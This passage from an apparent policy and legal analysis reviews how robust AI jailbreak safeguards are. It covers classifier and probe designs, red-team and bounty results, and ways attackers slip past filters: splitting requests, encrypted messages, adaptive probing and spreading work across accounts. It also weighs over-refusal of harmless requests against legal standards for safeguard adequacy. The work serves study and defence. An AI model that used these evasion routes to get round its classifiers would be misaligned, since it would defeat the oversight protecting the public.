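The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38% increase in refusals reported in the paper's abstract come from different systems. The human testers attacked a version that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38% belongs to the practical version, which had only automated tests. It represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

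The trial also revealed a software error that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through after a classifier had flagged the answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The oldest used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, so an attacker could hide a harmful meaning by splitting it between the request and the answer. The newer designs read the whole exchange. To save money, the last two designs run a cheap check on every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final design, the cheap check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity instead of its text.

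| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

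A "serious flaw" here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

The trend is encouraging, but it is based on few flaws. If the final design had been no better than the oldest, testers would have found about 3.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payment rules partway through.

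False positives have fallen less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the oldest design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final design uses about a fortieth as much as the second one.

Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks. Despite 569,000 attempts, none of the paid testers found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions against the third design. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

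### How long experts need

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The report also compares tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while the later one took over seven hours and required a new technique.

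That is about a 40-fold increase, but it may not measure progress over time. The institute doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same company, and it found large differences between companies even among recent models. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar spread, from about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models to about five hours for others.

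UK AISI often found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters more than the model's capability.

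The institute has also tested safeguards against the use of AI for hacking. OpenAI reports that the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the changes worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the version it released blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks that outside experts had found in separate tests. That result doesn't measure how long another expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

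Six or seven hours is a real obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but hardly one for a state weapons programme with its own specialists. A beginner would need far longer than an expert.

### Outside tests of the 2026 models

FAR.AI's tests in June and July 2026 allow a more direct comparison between companies. Its researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random jailbreaks, plus 500 that an experienced tester designed. They tried these on requests for help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear or explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

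| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-designed ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical minimum, since nobody found a universal jailbreak whose cost they could measure. In simplified form, if 1,000 random jailbreaks all fail, probably no more than about 0.3% of such jailbreaks work. A random search would therefore need over 300 tries on average to find one that works, and multiplying that number by the cost of a try gives the minimum price. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. In its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

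GPT-5.5 shows why that warning matters. FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreaks for it, although UK AISI had earlier broken its hacking safeguards in six hours. OpenAI's changes between the two tests may have fixed the problem. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which an expert with six hours would use.

FAR.AI probably also undercounted successful jailbreaks. Its AI graders, which decided whether answers were harmful, missed 23.6% of the successes that human judges identified and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the requests to score 75%, so some that worked on 80% or 90% may not have counted as universal. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the counted successes may have been useless to an attacker.

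Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5 are consistent with FAR.AI's. The automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said it hadn't yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex, realistic tasks. Participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the model's hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

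Three days after Fable 5's release, a narrow jailbreak prompted the export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off. This is consistent with the test results, because a model can withstand every attempt at a universal jailbreak and still have many narrow weaknesses. Anthropic's reported 99% for the repaired classifier covers only the technique used in that jailbreak, and the company gives no numbers for CAISI's tests.

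Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so someone may still have found a jailbreak one level below.

### What the percentages mean at scale

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, this is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300. If the company cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, it is less than 10% for 100 attempts but about 63% for 1,000. An attacker with a script can easily make 1,000 attempts unless the company notices and closes the account.

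A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 attempts. So after 3,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives the approximate limit for other test sizes. At a rate of 0.1%, a million harmful requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so 3,000 English questions reveal little about the failure rate in Swahili.

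False positives add up in the same way. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests will block 400,000 out of 100 million. If users also send 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier catches 99% of them, it will block about 400 harmless requests for every harmful one, even though both of its error rates are low.

Those mistakes won't affect all users equally. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. With an average of 0.4%, a chemistry teacher could see a refusal every day while most people never see one.

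### Attackers who learn

The 63% figure assumes the attempts are independent, but real attempts usually aren't. Someone who sends the same failed prompt 100 times may get the same refusal each time, so the formula can overstate the danger from attackers who don't vary their prompts.

Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success understates the danger from a skilled attacker. Each refusal gives the attacker a clue about what the safeguard detects, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 20 attempts. After 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 46% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with less than 10% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but FAR.AI's results show how much skill can matter. About 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of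 the expert's, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to that model.

Successful attacks aren't independent of one another. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works, it may keep working almost every time, and the attacker can share it with others. A company that counts failures per million attempts could therefore record one flaw in a year and still have thousands of harmful answers result from it.

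The same assumption of independence can make a safeguard look stronger than it is when a dangerous project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project had ten steps and needed a detailed answer for all of them, the attacker's chance of getting every answer would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a jailbreak that works on one step will often work on the next, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly all of them. The researchers acknowledge that treating the steps as independent is a simplification, and they present the model only as an illustration.

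### Why a test result ages

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July. On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the model's biology classifier with one that blocks far fewer requests. FAR.AI's biology result is therefore for the old classifier, though the new one may be just as hard to jailbreak.

New models can also improve in one field and get worse in another. FAR.AI's expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases drawn from real use, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the company's hacking policy 96.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 92.8% of the time, so the share of mistakes doubled. OpenAI has a separate monitor to catch some of these mistakes.

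A classifier can also become inadequate when the model it monitors is updated. If the new version can process a language or code that the classifier handles poorly, users can have conversations that the classifier can't reliably assess. New tools create similar gaps. FAR.AI tested only chat, so its results don't show what would happen if the same model could run programs or control a computer.

Long sessions are another weak point, because a user can spread a harmful request over many messages that each look innocent. In its tests, FAR.AI sent one message and sometimes a few scripted follow-ups. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, but cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words. A programmer who works with a model all day can easily exceed that.

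Attackers need less time when they use published techniques, as in the UK AISI test that took 10 minutes. Companies respond by blocking the exact prompts that circulate widely, but attackers can often adapt the idea behind them. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier estimates of the hours an expert needs may be too high for an attacker who has such a tool, unless companies have since found a defence.

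### Could a filter ever be perfect?

Anthropic's view that it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust is an informed opinion, not a proven result. Several theoretical arguments support it, but each depends on assumptions that a company may be able to change. The arguments also show only that some failures must be possible, not how often they would happen.

When a legitimate user and an attacker type the same question, a filter that checks only the text must either refuse both or help both. If the company also checks users' identities, it can tell them apart, at least until an attacker steals a legitimate user's password.

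A more formal argument applies to code. Under Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will behave in a particular way. So no filter can recognise all malicious programs without also blocking some harmless ones. But the theorem only rules out a filter that gets every case right. A filter that blocks every program it can't classify could in principle catch all the malicious ones, though users would have to put up with it blocking harmless ones too.

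Another argument is that a filter can miss requests the model understands, because companies usually make the filter smaller and cheaper to run than the model it guards. Cryptographers can design messages that take a lot of computing to read. If the model has enough computing power to read one and the filter doesn't, the filter can't tell what the user is asking for. This assumes that the filter lets through text it can't read and can't see the model's work. A probe can see some of that work because it reads the model's internal activity, where the meaning may be visible once the model has decoded the message. That is a good reason to use probes, though nobody has shown that the meaning will always be visible.

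Users can also split a dangerous project into harmless questions and spread them across different accounts or companies' models. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the whole project. But the user has to know how to divide the work and combine the answers, which takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to provide.

The last argument is that a language model chooses each word partly at random, so safety training normally makes a harmful answer very unlikely but not impossible. With unlimited attempts, an attacker would eventually get that answer, but no real attacker has that many. If each request had a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting it, someone who sent a million requests a day would wait about 2,700 years on average.

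## How robust must safeguards be to satisfy the law?

None of the rules described so far sets a percentage of attacks that a refusal safeguard must stop. They use words such as "insignificant", "proportionate" and "adequate", and the same filter could satisfy one rule and fail another. The strictest approach counts every failure against the company, while the most lenient ignores any failure that gives users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

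To compare the standards, suppose a chatbot normally refuses to look for security flaws in software. A user finds a narrow jailbreak that gets it to explain one flaw. The jailbreak works in 1% of attempts, and weaker models explain the same flaw to anyone who asks. Each standard comes from its own field, and no single law applies them all to such a chatbot.

A failure rate of 1% is realistic. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models, put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards against chemical weapons help at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

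### Judging by results

US export law comes closest to a zero-failure standard, because civil liability is strict. A company may still offer a model with an imperfect filter, but each failure can lead to a civil penalty.

Such a rule is simple to apply because nobody has to argue about how the company tested its filter. It also makes the company that profits from the model pay for the model's mistakes. The case for it is strongest when a single leak could do lasting damage, as with a missile guidance design.

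Probably no developer can comply with a rule that allows no failures. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in June 2026. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal rules, to show that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It doesn't establish how rare failures could become, but even the best-defended models still have some. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 tries, but someone else found one that produced help with cyberattacks. If every developer breaks the rule, officials have to choose whom to pursue, and those choices determine how robust safeguards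 must be in practice.

The European Data Protection Board's test for whether a model is anonymous is slightly less strict. The likelihood of extracting someone's personal data must be "insignificant", counting only methods that people are reasonably likely to use. This test suits harms that fall on one person, because a low average rate of leaks does not reduce the harm to a woman whose address is leaked.

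But a tiny failure rate is very hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million attempts without a failure. The Board's test protects each person in the training data, and no company could run three million attempts for each of them. Regulators therefore have to rely largely on other evidence, such as how the developer cleaned the data.

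The chatbot in the example fails the zero-failure standard the first time the jailbreak works. It probably fails the "insignificant" standard too, since a user with a script would need only about 100 attempts on average. Both standards concern this model's outputs, so it doesn't help that weaker models give the same answer. The consequences differ, though, because failing the privacy test means only that the GDPR applies to the model, and the company may still be able to run it lawfully.

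### Judging by effort

Under more of the rules, compliance depends on whether the company did enough. The UK's Online Safety Act requires "proportionate" measures from platforms, the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards, and under the EU ban on sexual images, "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are enough.

This standard is attractive because it is flexible. The same word can require a nearly perfect filter for nerve agents and a modest one for song lyrics, and legislators don't have to amend the law whenever somebody invents a new jailbreak. The chatbot would probably pass if the company had tested it sensibly and fixed the fault once it knew, because the leak is narrow and rare and does little harm.

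A developer deciding whether to launch needs more certainty than "probably", however. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about New York's proposed release ban. A company may learn what was reasonable only when a regulator fines it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would give developers more notice. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The proposal argues that courts face greater uncertainty about liability without such levels. But a list of required AI safeguards could go out of date with the next published jailbreak, whereas a nuclear hazard category can stay useful for decades.

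If the law refers to the state of the art, as the recitals to the EU ban do, a company can get some guidance from its competitors' safeguards. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, launched with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is more specific. It consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products, so a developer can hardly call them impossible. The standard can also become stricter as the industry improves.

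The standard set by a state-of-the-art rule can also stay low if the whole industry is careless. In the American case *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios had missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most other tugs had no radios either, but the court still held the owners responsible because radios were cheap and available. A state-of-the-art rule could reach the same result if it means the best technology available, but if it means what companies usually do, each company with weak safeguards makes compliance easier for the others.

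The result for the chatbot depends on which meaning applies and how comparable products perform. A 1% failure rate looks good if the same technique works on those products in 5% of attempts, but negligent if they have all blocked it.

### Judging by uplift

Under an uplift standard, a leak doesn't count if it adds nothing meaningful to what people can already get. A company can therefore focus its effort on answers that would change what an attacker can do, and let the model answer more ordinary questions. The chatbot passes this standard easily because weaker models explain the same flaw.

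The standard's weakness is that it loosens as rivals' safeguards get worse. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can relax its own because the information is now available, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same. Each decision might satisfy the standard, even though together they make dangerous information easier to get.

Lawmakers can choose a baseline that keeps one developer's weak safeguards from lowering the standard for others. California's SB 53 excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if people can find it in much the same form outside AI models, so a developer can't rely on the fact that a competitor's model already provides it. OpenAI's 2025 policy used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date also keeps the standard from falling, but it eventually becomes unrealistic, because a developer would still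 have to guard information that had been on the public internet for years.

Export law is slower to account for foreign availability. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can remove or modify a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but it assesses items one at a time. An AI company can't make that decision itself just because a Chinese model gives the same answer.

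### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic has tried to turn uplift into a rating. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking and has five levels: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

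- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The score falls if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and only an expert can tell them apart.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
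- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public prompt gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work can get zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair existed, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known ones.

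Adding up the scores can understate a danger, and the power to raise a score corrects for this. A secret technique that works on one vulnerability gets nothing for breadth and perhaps nothing for discoverability, even if that vulnerability could bring down a hospital network. The floor is meant to stop anyone from arguing a rating down afterwards, but the original scores still depend on judgement, so a company that wanted a lower level could argue that the capability gain was small.

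Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's example ratings: CJS-4 for a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, and CJS-0 for a harmless database attack from common tutorials.

As the Log4Shell example shows, a jailbreak's rating can fall from severe to CJS-0 once scanners can find the same vulnerability, even though the model's behavior has not changed.

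Anthropic measures the gain from a jailbreak against the tools available at the time of assessment. This makes sense for a team deciding what to repair today, but it would work badly for judging past conduct. Suppose a jailbreak reveals an unknown flaw in March, criminals use it in April, and ordinary scanners can find it by June. The jailbreak would score zero if assessed in June. A law that used the scale would have to make the comparison with the tools available on the date of the leak, or companies could benefit from delaying the assessment.

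### Who would do the grading?

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are drafting the scale with other partners, all sell AI models, so they have an interest in a scale on which most jailbreaks count as minor. Anthropic has a more specific interest because, by its own evidence, the jailbreak behind Fable 5's withdrawal would score CJS-0. These interests are a reason to have someone else check the scores, but not to ignore uplift, which a neutral official would also want to know about.

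Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading reports about their own models. A developer that advertises that its models withstood outside tests has a reason to understate a successful attack. They want published criteria, an independent expert to hear appeals and, later, a separate organisation to receive and grade reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has experience of the problem and may also benefit from the changes he proposes.

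*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would have the government assess jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each one and rate its universality, depth (whether it works only in a single exchange or also when the model carries out a long task by itself), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can get or copy it). Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth. The government would then choose a matching response, from asking for a repair to cutting off public access. CNAS doesn't specify which rating would justify which response, so a company still couldn't predict whether it would lose its permission.

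Resilient Cyber objects instead that the scale ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters much more on a model that can change a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. The objection is fair, though the article's author is a founding member of a competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article also notes that the US government used to set federal agencies' deadlines for repairing software according to CVSS, the severity scale that inspired Anthropic's. The government now considers circumstances such as whether attackers are using a flaw. Legislators could repeat the earlier mistake if they attached automatic deadlines to CJS levels.

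In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's. Support from more developers would make ratings easier to compare, but not independent. No law is known to use either scale.

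### Changing one fact at a time

The table starts with the chatbot's 1% jailbreak and changes one fact in each later row. Uplift is measured against Anthropic's baseline, which includes what other AI models can do.

| Facts | No failures | Insignificant likelihood | Reasonable measures | State of the art | No meaningful uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Fails | Probably fails | Probably passes | Depends on rivals | Passes |
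| It works once in a million attempts | Fails | Probably passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| No other model or tool gives the answer | Fails | Probably fails | Depends on the possible harm | Depends on rivals | Probably fails |
| It works on many tasks, but weaker models do them all too | Fails | Probably fails | Less likely to pass | Depends on rivals | Passes |
| The company has ignored it for three months | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Passes |

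Making the jailbreak 10,000 times less reliable helps most under the "insignificant" standard, because someone who made 1,000 attempts would then have only about a 0.1% chance of success. Under strict liability, the company would still commit a violation whenever the jailbreak worked, but it would have far fewer violations to pay for.

Whether the company ignored the jailbreak matters most under the effort-based standards. Under a pure uplift standard, the company has no reason to fix it, even after a warning. That could be a mistake, because someone might turn a harmless technique into a dangerous one.

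Uplift also can't replace the other standards for every kind of output. If the chatbot produced a naked picture of a real woman instead of a security flaw, the fact that other apps can make the same picture would not be a defence under the EU ban.

A company can also change what counts as a jailbreak by allowing answers it used to block. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but to permit some vulnerability discovery, so a prompt that once counted as a jailbreak might now be an ordinary request. This would matter if the law only held the company to its own published policy, but export law would treat a controlled answer the same way whether or not the company meant to block it.

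The original case closely resembles the Amazon jailbreak as Anthropic describes it. The Commerce Department still imposed export controls within days, under a power that didn't require it to apply any of these five standards.

### Does the law count harmless requests that a model refuses?

For any given classifier, a stricter standard usually means more false positives. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless requests average 0, harmful ones average 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the company sets the cut-off so that it misses 1% of harmful requests, it blocks about 4.7% of harmless ones. To miss only 0.1%, it has to block 18% of harmless requests, and to miss 0.01%, it has to block 39%.

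These numbers are invented, but they show why blocking the last few harmful requests can mean refusing many harmless ones. A better classifier would reduce that problem. If harmful requests averaged 5 instead of 4, the company could still miss only 0.1% of them while blocking 2.8% of harmless requests instead of 18%. A strict standard may therefore encourage research that eventually reduces both kinds of error, though until then users have to put up with the refusals.

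In computer security, even a better classifier may not help much. During the Fable 5 shutdown, Willison (2026) quoted the objection that the disputed capability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs".

Neither strict liability under export law nor the privacy test for anonymity takes refusals of legitimate requests into account. A company that blocked every engineering question would fare better under the export rules than one that answered them but leaked a single controlled design.

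Standards based on proportionality give more weight to the cost of a safeguard. In American negligence law, courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a stricter filter would prevent two leaks a year that each did $50,000 of damage, but would also block harmless work worth $1 million, this test wouldn't require it. The hard part is putting a dollar value on the leaks, especially if one could be catastrophic.

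The UK's Online Safety Act comes closer to expressly taking account of false positives, because it requires platforms to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms to consider fundamental rights when they reduce risks. Neither law sets a maximum rate of mistaken refusals, and both mainly cover platforms. They therefore give little help to a programmer whose chatbot refuses to check her code.

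Regulators could start by measuring how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that combines both measures in one score. It also tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. A combined score is useful to someone choosing a model, but a legal standard would need a separate limit for each error. Otherwise a developer could offset harmful answers by answering more harmless questions.

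## Who has to prove that the safeguards work?

Who has the burden of proof depends on who is complaining. A company has to show that its safeguards work when it pleads fair use or answers a privacy regulator. Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, although a new EU directive will make that easier to prove for software released from 9 December 2026. The US government restricted Fable 5 without proving anything in public.

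The party that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence leaves a fact in doubt. The other party may still have to produce evidence. For example, a court can order a company to hand over test results that hurt its own case. The outcome also depends on how closely the court reviews an official's decision, because a judge may weigh the evidence afresh or check only that the official had the power to act.

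| Dispute | Who produces the evidence | Who loses if doubt remains | How closely a court looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use in the US | The developer, then the copyright owner in reply | The developer | It weighs the evidence itself |
| Accountability under the GDPR | The company | The company | It can review the regulator's decision in full |
| Serious risks under the EU AI Act | The developer, in reports to the AI Office | The Commission, if it wants to impose a fine | It can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |
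| A US "is informed" letter | Nobody, in public | The company | Hardly at all |
| Negligence | The injured person, with documents from the company | The injured person | It weighs the evidence itself |
| The new EU product liability rules | The injured person, then the company if the court orders it | The injured person, unless the court presumes a defect | It weighs the evidence itself |

In *Kadrey*, Meta had to prove its fair use defence. But once it produced evidence that its models hadn't hurt the market for the authors' books, the authors needed evidence to the contrary, and they had almost none. So a copyright owner can lose for lack of evidence even when the developer bears the burden of proof.

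Under the GDPR, the burden of proof stays with the company even after an attack. Hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, and some of those people sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 (case C-340/21) that the agency had to prove its security had been appropriate, and that a successful hack doesn't by itself show that security was inadequate. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a company whose chatbot leaks a man's address through a jailbreak will have to prove that its filter was appropriate, though he will still have to prove that the leak harmed him.

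Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies that have signed it should delay a model's release if it is unclear whether the model's risks are acceptable. But if a signatory releases the model anyway, the Commission has to prove a violation before it can impose a fine. The company can't protect itself by staying silent, because the Commission can also fine it for withholding information or giving misleading answers.

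### When the government's evidence is secret

The Commerce Department acted on Fable 5 while the facts were still in dispute, and Anthropic lost its permission in the meantime. The four Members of Congress (2026) who wrote to Lutnick that month asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria the model would have to meet to return, and who would apply them. They offered to hold a classified meeting, so secrecy alone wouldn't have prevented an answer, but no public reply is known.

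A court would probably have learned little more. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge can decide either point without considering whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

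A company might at least get to see part of the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the US government had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but the court wouldn't review the President's judgement about national security. Ralls had already bought the wind farms, so it had property that the Constitution protected. An AI company would find it harder to show that the Constitution protects its freedom to export.

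American judges can read classified evidence privately, but then they hear only the government's explanation of it. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the party barred from seeing it, usually without being able to discuss it with that party. A special advocate could work better when the evidence is a jailbreak than when it is a spy's report, because a cleared expert can run the prompt and see what the model produces.

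### What the new product liability rules change

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If hackers used a chatbot's help to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital wouldn't. A woman humiliated by a fake nude picture would need a medically recognised psychological injury to claim.

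Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot, gets it to write a destructive program and uses it to wipe a family's computer, including their photographs. The family would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. The directive helps them in several ways.

Claimants first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a chat that police found on the criminal's laptop. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The company may even have to write a new document that explains its test results clearly. If it refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

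If the company does cooperate but the technology is too complex for the family to prove the defect or the causal link, they only have to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so the family's burden of proof is lighter but hasn't moved to the company.

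A court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes. This probably won't help the family, because the recitals limit foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour, and the criminal's jailbreak, though predictable, was unlawful. The family could argue instead that weak security is itself a defect, since the recitals also discuss third parties who exploit vulnerabilities. The company might respond that the harm came from information in an answer, and that the directive doesn't count information as a product. The stronger argument is that the defect lies in the software that should have refused, but no court has yet ruled on this.

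A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer still controls the product. A company that loosened its chatbot's classifier after launch, or left a known jailbreak unrepaired, couldn't use this defence by showing that the chatbot was safe when released.

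The company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Its own ignorance isn't enough, so a jailbreak already posted on a public forum would defeat the defence. If the jailbreak was new, the outcome might depend on whether the court describes the defect as a vulnerability to that particular prompt, which perhaps nobody could have discovered, or as a vulnerability to jailbreaks in general, which every developer knows about.

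The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December, one day earlier than the original text said, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). A model released in June may therefore remain under the old rules, though a substantial update that changes the risk enough could bring it under the new ones.

Each EU country also has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Where the national law is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although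 judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

Results may also differ between countries that implement the directive on time. As Reed Smith explains, Finland won't let companies rely on the undiscoverable-defect defence, while Germany mostly will. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions, which may conflict with the directive.

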